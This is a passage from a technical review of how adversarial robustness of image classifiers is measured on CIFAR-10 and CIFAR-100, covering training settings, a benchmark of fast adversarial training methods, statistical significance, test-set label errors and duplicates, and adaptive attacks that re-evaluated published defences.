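Weight decay has the largest effect, a difference of 5.76 points between two values that were in common use. It hardly changes clean accuracy, so tuning for clean accuracy would not reveal the problem. Networks with low weight decay also overfit sooner, which might have explained the result. To test this, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate much earlier for those networks, before they overfitted. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

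The batch normalisation mode matters much less for robustness. Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network, using a mean and variance taken from either the current batch (train mode) or running averages (evaluation mode). Papers differ in which mode they use to compute the training perturbations. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

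Batch size is harder to judge because the best learning rate depends on it. At a learning rate of 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the WideResNet's PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size gave 55.49%, so most of the loss came from a learning rate that no longer suited the batch size.

Using fewer attack steps early in training looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack. It raised clean accuracy by four points and lowered PGD-10 accuracy by less than one, but it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by almost two.

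### How one setting changes a ranking

Pang and colleagues made the same change in weight decay for four training methods on CIFAR-10, all with a WideResNet-34-10 and batch normalisation in train mode. FGSM-RS trains with a single gradient step from a random start, and FreeAT reuses each batch several times to save computation. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain |
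|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Plain PGD | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| FreeAT | 44.24 | 45.66 | 1.42 |
| FGSM-RS | 42.99 | 44.06 | 1.07 |

TRADES leads plain PGD training at both weight decay values. However, the original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 with evaluation mode, while Rice and colleagues trained their plain version with 0.0005 and train mode. When each method uses its own original settings, the ranking reverses, with plain training at 52.19% and TRADES at 51.54%. Part of the gain credited to early stopping probably came from better weight decay.

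Pang and colleagues put the gain from retuning TRADES at about four points, but their own results show gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network, the batch-normalisation mode and the exact perturbation limit. The gain over the original authors' network, which is the one people were citing, is only about 1.6 points. At a limit of 0.031, that network scores 53.08% in Croce and Hein's test, while the rerun with the original settings scores 51.85% and the retuned version 54.64%.

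These experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other datasets. Weight decay could well matter as much on CIFAR-100, which has the same overfitting problem, but we can only guess at the size of its effect there.

### The FastAT Benchmark

The FastAT Benchmark applies one recipe to many fast adversarial training methods on CIFAR-100. These methods aim to get most of the benefit of PGD training from perturbations that take less compute to generate, usually a single gradient step.

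Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) reports a run at a budget of 16/255 in which robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates. The network had learned to resist the single-step attack used in training and almost nothing else. A stronger attack on the training images is enough to reveal this failure. Robust overfitting, by contrast, appears only on images outside the training set, under the same attack used in training.

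Pan and Yao rewrote 19 fast methods in one codebase and added two versions of plain PGD training, one of them with weight averaging. Every network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 images alone, with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing of 0.4. For each run, they held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. The figures below are averages over three random seeds, and all except training time are percentages.

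| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62 | 32.31 | 26.90 | 117 |
| LIET | 50.47 | 32.64 | 26.64 | 39 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61 | 32.18 | 26.29 | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79 | 32.42 | 26.20 | 31 |
| FGSM-FUAP | 56.29 | 31.76 | 25.95 | 50 |
| FGSM-CUAP | 55.12 | 31.65 | 25.85 | 48 |
| FGSM-UAP | 57.84 | 31.43 | 25.84 | 44 |
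| GradAlign | 54.61 | 31.21 | 25.37 | 94 |
| ZeroGrad | 57.25 | 30.70 | 25.00 | 34 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 59.60 | 31.42 | 24.86 | 35 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22 | 30.58 | 24.86 | 34 |
| N-AAER | 51.95 | 27.37 | 22.74 | 29 |
| GAT | 65.52 | 27.66 | 22.06 | 49 |
| FreeAT | 48.98 | 27.39 | 21.76 | 33 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 59.11 | 26.68 | 21.44 | 112 |
| FGSM-RS | 49.00 | 27.50 | 21.42 | 34 |
| ELLE | 47.48 | 26.68 | 21.21 | 49 |
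| FGSM-PCO | 64.45 | 26.32 | 19.97 | 47 |
| SSAT | 66.79 | 24.88 | 18.83 | 36 |
| FGSM-AT | 39.50 | 21.42 | 16.62 | 35 |
| NuAT | 52.63 | 25.37 | 14.41 | 52 |

Most of the methods differ in how they choose the starting point of the single step or in what they add to the training loss. N-FGSM starts from unusually strong random noise, FGSM-PGI starts from gradients of earlier training updates, and the three UAP methods start from a perturbation that works on many images at once. GradAlign adds a loss term that penalises gradients that point in different directions at neighbouring points.

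The three methods with the highest clean accuracy, SSAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO, are among the less robust. SSAT loses 72% of its correct predictions to AutoAttack, compared with 53% for PGD with weight averaging. Someone who wants accuracy on ordinary images and expects few attacks might still prefer SSAT.

FGSM-AT is the oldest method and the most prone to sudden collapse, yet its score is well above zero. This is probably because the checkpoint rule can select an epoch from before the collapse. FGSM-AT's clean accuracy of 39.50%, the lowest of all the methods, is consistent with a network saved early in training. The same rule applies to every method, but it helps unstable methods more.

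Pan and Yao report that most methods rank similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but NuAT has the best AutoAttack score of the 19 fast methods on CIFAR-10 (50.10%) and the worst on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. FGSM-PCO falls from ninth on CIFAR-10 to sixteenth on CIFAR-100. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore only moderate evidence that a method will do well on CIFAR-100, especially if the method was hard to stabilise.

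### Which baseline the fast methods match

The benchmark's main claim is that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less compute. On CIFAR-100, 13 of the 19 fast methods have a higher AutoAttack score than PGD without weight averaging, but none has a higher score than PGD with it. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where 15 fast methods score higher than PGD without weight averaging (44.33%) and none scores higher than PGD with it (50.49%).

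Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ beside the ones in training, $\theta$, and uses the second set for testing. With the benchmark's decay rate of 0.9995, the rule is

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.9995\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.0005\,\theta_t .$$

If the average is updated after every batch, it covers about the last 2,000 updates, or roughly five epochs at this batch size. Averaging needs no extra gradients and added only 4% to the PGD training time on CIFAR-100. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.46 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.49 points.

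The paper is unclear about which methods used weight averaging. It describes averaging as part of every method's set-up, but reports one PGD row with it and one without. PGD training took 1.31 GB of memory without averaging and 1.39 GB with it. The simplest single-step methods, such as FGSM-AT and N-FGSM, also took 1.39 GB, so probably all the fast methods stored a second set of weights for averaging and only the plain PGD row did not. If so, only the PGD row with averaging is a matched baseline.

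The fast methods still do well against that baseline. LIET is 0.26 points less robust under AutoAttack and takes a third of the training time, but its clean accuracy is 7.15 points lower, which a comparison of only robustness and training time would miss. FGSM-PGI may be the better trade-off, since it is about 0.6 points less robust and one point less accurate on clean images, and takes 38% of the time.

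The choice of attack can also change the ranking when methods are this close. LIET leads the averaged baseline by 0.33 points under PGD-10 but trails it under AutoAttack, so a paper that reported only PGD results could have claimed that LIET surpassed PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, LIET leads the averaged baseline under AutoAttack, but by only 0.11 points.

Plain PGD training on CIFAR-100 now has several quite different scores, all from networks of similar size without outside data.

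| Version of plain PGD training | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, late checkpoint | 21.4 | 18.95 |
| Rice and colleagues, best checkpoint | 28.1 | about 23 to 26 (estimate) |
| Pan and Yao, without weight averaging | 26.68 | 21.44 |
| Pan and Yao, with weight averaging | 32.31 | 26.90 |

The AutoAttack scores span almost eight points, although the training loss is essentially the same throughout. A new method at 25% would comfortably beat two of these baselines, about match a third, and lose to the fourth. Before accepting a claimed gain over "PGD training", a reader needs to know which version the paper used, especially whether both methods had weight averaging and the same checkpoint rule.

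### When one recipe is unfair

A shared recipe can still favour some methods, because its settings may suit them better than others. In the weight-decay experiment on CIFAR-10, plain PGD training gained 3.47 points from the higher value and FGSM-RS gained 1.07. The measured robustness loss from single-step training was therefore 5.7 points when both methods used the lower value and 8.1 when both used the higher one.

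Some components perform badly with the wrong settings. Pang and colleagues tested several activation functions, which determine how each unit in the network responds to its input. They had to lower weight decay to 0.00005 for four of these functions because the usual 0.0005 made the networks much worse. A benchmark that fixed weight decay at 0.0005 would have ranked those four at the bottom, mostly because of that setting rather than their merits.

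N-AAER may be a case of this in the FastAT Benchmark. It adds the method of Lin and colleagues to N-FGSM. They noticed that some perturbations meant to raise the training loss lower it instead, and that these abnormal examples multiply as catastrophic overfitting sets in. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathrm{AAER}=\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\,\big(\lambda_2 A+\lambda_3 B\big).$$

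Here $n$ of the $m$ images in a batch are abnormal. $A$ is how much the perturbation lowers their loss on average, and $B$ is how much more their logits move than those of normal examples, or zero if they move less. The three weights λ set the strength of the penalty.

Lin and colleagues claim that the penalty prevents collapse and improves robustness. In the FastAT Benchmark, N-AAER scores 22.74% on CIFAR-100, 2.12 points below N-FGSM without the penalty. Setting $\lambda_1=0$ reduces N-AAER to N-FGSM, so a tuning search that included zero should have roughly matched N-FGSM. The lower score suggests that the weights didn't suit this recipe. Better weights still might not put N-AAER ahead, since N-FGSM was fairly stable at 8/255 and may have had little need for the penalty.

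Pan and Yao load a separate settings file for each method but don't describe searching for the best values. They also helped to design LIET and the three UAP methods, all of which finish in the top seven. This is not evidence of bias, but researchers know good settings for their own methods, and a shared recipe can end up close to those settings. The label smoothing of 0.4 is one setting worth varying, because in Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy peaked at a smoothing of 0.3 and had begun to fall at 0.4.

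### Equal tuning budgets

Pang and colleagues recommend tuning the training settings on held-out images, or else using a set-up that has proved itself over time. For a comparison, tuning is fair only if every method gets the same amount of it, including the baseline. Let $H_m$ be a set of $B$ candidate settings for method $m$, with the same $B$ for all methods. The researcher trains one network with each setting, then keeps

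$$\hat h_m=\arg\max_{h\in H_m} V_m(h),$$

where $V_m(h)$ is robust accuracy on the held-out images. Only the network with settings $\hat h_m$ goes on to the test set.

Giving every method the same number of trials favours simple methods. Trying five values for each of AAER's three weights makes 125 combinations, while plain PGD training has no comparable weights to set. Twenty trials would therefore cover a good part of the search needed for plain training but only a small part of the search needed for AAER. This limit fairly reflects the work a new user would face, but it may understate what AAER can do. Reporting the best result after 5, 20 and 100 trials would let readers tell whether a method is weak or just hard to tune.

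If the methods were given equal computing time instead, LIET would get about three trials for each trial of the baseline, because single-step training takes about a third as long as PGD training. That is the right budget for someone with a fixed number of GPU-hours, but an equal number of trials is better for isolating the effect of the training method.

The held-out score also needs to come from a strong attack. With PGD-10, a hyperparameter search can favour settings that mask gradients, such as low values of β in TRADES, and more trials make this more likely. Running at least targeted APGD on the held-out images would reduce this risk.

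At this scale, tuning each version separately may take less computation than expected. One run of all 21 versions on CIFAR-100 takes about 17 hours, based on the sum of the FastAT Benchmark's training times. Trying twenty settings for each would take about 350 hours, or two weeks on a single GPU of the same type. The search could also include TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation and LBGAT, which are prominent on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard but absent from the benchmark.

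## How large a difference must be to count

Two training methods with the same recipe, data and tuning budget will almost never get exactly the same robust accuracy. Part of any gap is luck, which comes from the choice of test images, the random seed of each training run, and which result the researcher reports. On CIFAR-100, luck alone can easily produce a gap of a third of a percentage point between two good networks, but rarely more than one point unless one of the training methods is unstable.

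### Sampling error

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the photographs that could have been in CIFAR-100. Suppose a network keeps the correct label under attack on a share $p$ of such photographs. Each test image is then like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. One toss has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent tosses has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured share $\hat p$ and the true one, is therefore

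$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of robust accuracy for the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list is $\sqrt{0.4267\times0.5733/10{,}000}=0.0049$, or 0.49 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way.

| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% range around 42.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 41.7 to 43.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 40.7 to 44.6 |
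| 1,000 | 1.56 | 39.6 to 45.7 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 33.0 to 52.4 |

Halving the sampling error requires four times as many images. Some researchers attack only part of the test set to save time, but with 1,000 images, the range of sampling error around the measured accuracy is six percentage points wide.

Sampling error matters only for claims about images outside the test set. On the 10,000 test images, a deterministic network either withstands a given attack on an image or doesn't, so the count is exact. Rerunning the attack changes the count very little. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) repeated its evaluations of nine networks three times and found variation mostly around 0.1 points. Most readers, however, want to know whether the network would also do better on new images.

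### Two networks on the same images

Comparing two networks' separate uncertainty ranges exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Both networks are tested on the same images, so an unusually easy test set would raise both scores. Only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly provide evidence about which is better.

McNemar's test uses only those images. Let $b$ be the number that only network A gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only network B gets right. If the networks are equally robust, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The difference $b-c$ then averages zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, which gives

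$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if the networks were equally robust.

Two WideResNet-28-10 networks on the leaderboard differ by 0.35 points, or 35 images. If exactly one of them is right on about 1,200 images, then $z=35/\sqrt{1200}\approx1.0$, and two equally robust networks would show a gap at least this large about three times in ten. If the networks' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,760 images and $z$ would be only 0.5.

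The figure of 1,200 is an assumption. RobustBench publishes each network's total score but not its result on each image, and the totals determine only $b-c$. The 35-image gap would be significant if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 320 images. With 1,200 disagreements, the gap would have to be at least 68 images, or 0.68 points. Anyone could count the disagreements by downloading both networks, running AutoAttack on each and listing the images it still classifies correctly. A paper could easily include such a list, since it is only 10,000 zeros and ones.

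### Luck in training

Even a decisive McNemar's test shows only that one set of trained weights is more robust than another. Papers usually claim more, namely that one training method is better. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the images and perturbs them from random starting points, so every run of a method gives a different network. Write the robust accuracy of one run of method A as $\mu_A+s_A$, where $\mu_A$ is the method's average over many runs and $s_A$ is the luck of this run. The measured gap is then

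$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(s_A-s_B).$$

With only one run of each method, the measured difference combines the effect of the method with the effect of the random seed, and the two can't be separated. Testing on more images doesn't help, because each method still has only one seed.

Repeated runs help, and a few CIFAR-100 studies report them. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) compared TRADES with a new loss that penalises how much an attack changes the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores. They trained each version three times. The table lists their results with those of Pan and Yao and of Lin and colleagues, who also used three runs per method. Lin and colleagues attacked with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, and the other two groups used AutoAttack.

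| Study | Training method | Network | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | TRADES | WideResNet-70-16 | 29.93 | 0.14 |
| Mao and colleagues | New loss | WideResNet-70-16 | 31.05 | 0.15 |
| Pan and Yao | PGD with weight averaging | ResNet-18 | 26.90 | 0.17 |
| Pan and Yao | PGD without weight averaging | ResNet-18 | 21.44 | 0.23 |
| Pan and Yao | NuAT | ResNet-18 | 14.41 | 3.29 |
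| Lin and colleagues | PGD-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 27.87 | 0.12 |
| Lin and colleagues | FGSM-RS | PreActResNet-18 | 10.58 | 13.10 |

For stable methods, the standard deviation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and the median across all 21 versions in the FastAT Benchmark is 0.26. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be half as large or several times larger, so the agreement between studies is better evidence than any single row. A working figure of 0.25 points seems reasonable. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is then about $\sqrt2\times0.25=0.35$ points. None of these runs used 50 million synthetic images, so the figure may differ for the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

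The mean is less informative for unstable methods. The FGSM-RS row has such a large spread because some runs collapsed and others didn't, and Lin and colleagues kept the final weights of every run. Few networks trained this way would score close to the mean of 10.58%. TRADES can be unstable too, as the ten-point gap between Li and colleagues' twin networks showed.

Certified robustness can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to prove for 100 images that no perturbation within a small budget would change the prediction. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness. They also list 11 papers on certified robustness that report improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence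 intervals. These findings are a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but the 28.9-point figure is a poor guide to CIFAR-100, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to keep robustness steady, and the largest spread came at the budget where about half the proofs succeeded.

### What repeated runs can establish

With $k$ runs per method and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

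$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}.$$

The gain Mao and colleagues reported easily passes this test. Their loss beat TRADES by 1.12 points under AutoAttack, with a standard error of 0.12. They followed the published TRADES settings, trained both versions for 400 epochs without extra data, and chose each checkpoint on 1,024 held-out images. Their claim is one of the better-supported ones for a loss function on CIFAR-100, although the lead was about twice as large under 40-step PGD, at 2.37 points.

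Several gaps in the FastAT Benchmark are less certain. LIET trails PGD with weight averaging by 0.26 points, and the standard error of that gap is 0.12. A gap of about two standard errors would be borderline with many runs. With only three runs per method, the usual threshold is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unclear which method is more robust.

The gap between N-FGSM and N-AAER is much larger, at 2.12 points in favour of N-FGSM, but N-AAER's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.17. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, and it would need to be about 3.5 to count because nearly all the noise comes from one method's three runs. Lin and colleagues found the opposite order, with N-AAER ahead by 0.52 points, but that gap is also too small to count. The two studies therefore don't really contradict each other, and the case that the benchmark's settings hurt N-AAER is weaker than a two-point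 loss suggests.

Detecting a small gap takes many runs: if the standard deviation is 0.25 points for each method, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.35 points requires about nine runs per method. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 50 million synthetic images takes about 370 GPU-hours per run, so all 18 runs would take more than 6,600 GPU-hours. This probably explains why so many papers train each large network once, but the compute needed for more runs doesn't make the conclusion from a single run any more reliable.

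### Are lucky networks really better?

A network with a lucky seed might be more robust in general, or it might only suit the test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 60,000 ordinary training runs that differed only in their seeds. The runs averaged 94.42%, and the best exceeded 95%. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so choosing a lucky network gained almost nothing on new images.

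Jordan explains this by independent errors. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's error on one image says nothing about its errors on the others, the variance of accuracy between runs is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this sum, so all the variation comes from borderline images, which a run gets right or wrong by chance. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points for Jordan's longest training runs, and he measured 0.149. It failed for short runs, where some networks really were better than others.

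The same reasoning gives a rough check on the 1,200 disagreements assumed above. Two runs of one method disagree about image $i$ with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so they should disagree on about $2n^2\sigma^2$ images. A standard deviation of 0.15 points implies 450 disagreements, and 0.25 points implies 1,250. Networks trained with different losses should disagree more often than two runs of the same method, so 1,200 looks reasonable and fewer than 320 looks unlikely. This check assumes that a result about clean accuracy also holds for robust accuracy. If some seeds do give more robust networks, the same standard deviation would imply fewer disagreements.

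There are signs that some seeds do. The gap between the twin TRADES networks is far too large to come from borderline images. Le and Cao also split their 100 MNIST images in half, and the networks with more certified images in one half nearly always had more in the other (a correlation of at least 0.97). On photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Researchers could run Jordan's test on existing results for stable adversarial training on CIFAR-100 if they kept the outcome for each image.

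### Picking the best result

Researchers often train several versions of a method and report the best. If they choose by test score, the winner's score is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. In that case, if the scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, the best is expected to exceed the average by about 1.16σ for five versions, 1.54σ for ten and 1.87σ for twenty. With σ at 0.25 points, that is a gain of 0.29, 0.38 or 0.47 points from selection alone.

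Trying eight or nine versions would therefore be enough to produce a 0.35-point lead over a baseline trained only once. This is true whether the versions differ in seed, β, augmentation settings or small changes to the loss, and readers can't tell how many were tried if a paper describes only the final one. Choosing among 200 checkpoints of a single run creates a bias in the same direction, but a much smaller one than choosing among 200 independent runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike.

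Choosing between versions of a method on held-out training images removes the bias, even if the held-out set is small. At a robust accuracy of 30%, an estimate from 1,024 images has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the researcher will often pick a slightly inferior version. The method then looks a little worse than it could, which is a safer mistake than making it look better.

### Wrong labels

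More runs and more careful selection can't correct faults in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimate that at least 5.85% of CIFAR-100 test labels are wrong. They trained a network on the training images, then fine-tuned it on parts of the test set so that it could predict each test image's label without having learned from that label. From these predictions they estimated how often each class is mistaken for each other class, and flagged the 2,235 images whose labels looked most doubtful.

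Five crowd workers then judged each flagged image, choosing between the given label, the network's suggestion, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, and found 585 wrong labels. A majority preferred the suggested label for 318 of these. For another 210, the workers reached no majority, and some of those pictures may be too blurred at 32 by 32 pixels for anyone to be sure. The total could also be too low, because nobody checked the 7,765 images that the method didn't flag.

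Northcutt and colleagues tested how label errors affect rankings only for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and only for clean accuracy. Correcting the labels did not change the order of the networks. However, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels, presumably because they had learned the same mistakes from the training set.

They didn't measure robust accuracy, but the effect on it can be roughly estimated. If the leading CIFAR-100 network fails on all 585 images, removing them would raise its score from 42.67% to 45.3%. The gap between two networks would change much less. Suppose the networks disagree on 12% of the mislabelled images, the same rate as in the example of 1,200. That is 70 images, and if each is equally likely to count in favour of either network, removing them would typically shift the gap by about eight images, or 0.08 points. The shift could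 be larger if one network matches the wrong labels more often than the other.

### Repeated photographs

About a tenth of the CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate, usually in the training set, so a network can get them right by memorising the training image. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 104 with one elsewhere in the test set. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were clearly different. Most duplicates were the same photograph with its colour, scale or position changed, but some were different photographs that looked very similar.

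Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR-100. They tested six ordinarily trained networks on both versions. Clean error rose by 2.73 points on average, with a range of 2.33 to 3.52, but the ranking stayed the same. The rises for the four most accurate networks were within 0.2 points of each other. Duplicates therefore make every network look more accurate but have little effect on the gaps between good ones, at least for clean accuracy.

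Barz and Denzler didn't run any attacks either. If the leading network classifies all 891 duplicated images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on the other 9,109 is 37.1%, so duplicates could inflate its score by at most 5.6 points. The true inflation is probably well below that, because a network can misclassify even its training images under attack.

Duplicates may matter more for comparisons between checkpoints. Test images with a copy in the training set should behave partly like training images, which would make robust overfitting look milder than it is. They would also make a method that encourages memorisation look better than it is. Checking this would take little compute, since ciFAIR-100 requires new attacks on only about a thousand replacement images per network.

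### Typical gains against these errors

The table compares some CIFAR-100 gains in AutoAttack accuracy with the two kinds of chance variation that are easiest to quantify. The paired-test column gives the number of disagreements between the two networks below which McNemar's test would find the gain significant, so the actual number doesn't have to be assumed. "Any" means that the gain would be significant however often the networks disagreed. The last column divides the gain by its standard error due to random seeds, using measured standard deviations where there are three runs and an assumed standard deviation of 0.25 points per method where there is only one.

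| Comparison | Gain (points) | Runs per method | Paired test significant below | Gain ÷ seed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 over WideResNet-70-16, equal epochs | 0.07 | 1 | 12 disagreements | 0.2 |
| PGD with weight averaging over LIET | 0.26 | 3 | no per-run scores | 2.1 |
| Cui's loss over Wang's network, both 28-10 | 0.35 | 1 | 320 disagreements | 1.0 |
| AutoAugment, Cui's 34-10 | 0.61 | 1 | 970 disagreements | 1.7 |
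| New loss of Mao and colleagues over TRADES | 1.12 | 3 | no per-run scores | 9.5 |
| ViT-L/2 over WideResNet-70-16, three times the epochs | 1.40 | 1 | 5,100 disagreements | 4.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 over 28-10, Wang | 3.84 | 1 | any | 11 |
| Weight averaging in PGD training | 5.46 | 3 | no per-run scores | 33 |
| Extra photographs, Gowal's 70-16 | 6.85 | 1 | any | 19 |

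## What re-evaluations with tailored attacks found

In 2024, a new defence scored 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, more than five points above the best network on the leaderboard. Attacks designed for that defence later lowered its score to about 14%. A measured gain can be many times its standard error and still be false, because the standard error reflects chance variation across test images and random seeds, not how close the attack came to the worst case.

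Most adaptive attacks succeed by getting around gradient masking, so it helps to know what causes it.

### How gradients become useless

When a defence adds random noise to the image before classifying it, the usual remedy for the noisy gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ runs with independent noise $r_i$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

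The random part of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many gradient computations.

For rounding and other operations with jumps, the remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth stand-in for the awkward step when computing the gradient. Suppose a step $q$ cleans the image before a network $h$ classifies it. If $q(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can treat $q$ as if it did nothing:

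$$\nabla_x h(q(x))\approx\nabla_u h(u)\Big|_{u=q(x)}.$$

Gradients also vanish when outputs saturate, as in the CIFAR-10 network whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled. The attacker can then switch to another loss or remove the last operations before the output.

A more general method is to build a copy of the defence without the troublesome part, attack the copy, and feed the resulting images to the real defence. This is a fair test because any image within the budget that fools the real defence counts, however the attacker found it. But the copy has to be very similar to the original. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a separately trained network of the same architecture is usually a poor substitute, and that even the best attacks using one typically succeed less than half the time.

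### Thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using only well-known tools. Nearly all the original papers had already included some adaptive attack. Since well-known tools were enough to lower the accuracy further, the problem was how those attacks were designed or run.

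The table gives four of the cases, all on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent.

| Defence | ε | Original accuracy | After re-evaluation | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 | Averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 | Removed the last operations and used the margin loss |
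| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Larger steps, more steps and a second type of attack |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 | Averaged gradients through the random mixing step |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to spoil the gradient. As the image changes, the loss stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again, so the gradient at one point is valid only in a tiny region around it. Averaging over a wider neighbourhood recovers the overall slope. The original paper had tried attacks without gradients, but only by transferring images from a separately trained copy.

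Simpler attacks were enough to break the ensemble-diversity defence. Tripling the step size of PGD lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of ten lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original succeeded on the remaining images. The first evaluation had used several attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD, so they were likely to fail together.

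Mixup inference blends the incoming image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its designers had tested it by running several attacks that ignored the blending, then averaging the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at every step of the attack. Against their attack, the blending added almost nothing to the 42.5% that the adversarially trained network inside the defence scores on its own.

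Another re-evaluated defence used a detector to reject attacked images, as Lorenz and colleagues propose. It checks whether adding noise to an image changes the network's logits unusually, and its original paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD images stand out because the network is abnormally confident about them, and images from minimal-perturbation attacks stand out because they lie too close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made each attacked image produce logits that matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once they also averaged over the noise.

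Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, and left out ones they expected to fail in the same way. Because this isn't a random sample, it can't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they selected, so they didn't choose the cases by outcome. That all thirteen failed is good evidence that an adaptive attack by a defence's own designers is often too weak.

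### The ensemble that claimed 51%

The highest claims for CIFAR-100 come from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their defence combines two ideas.

The first is a multi-resolution input. The defence shrinks each image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies again, and stacks them with the full 32-pixel version, giving 12 colour channels instead of three. It also adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small, constant movements of the human eye.

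The second idea uses the network's intermediate layers. They found that a perturbation designed to fool the final layer usually leaves the earlier layers' representations of the image intact. An attacked image of a dog might be classified as a car at the output but still as a dog from the features halfway through the network. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the predictions into a "self-ensemble".

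Simply averaging the predictions would let one badly fooled layer outvote the others. CrossMax, their method of combining them, prevents this in three steps:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit, so its favourite class scores 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score any layer gave that class.
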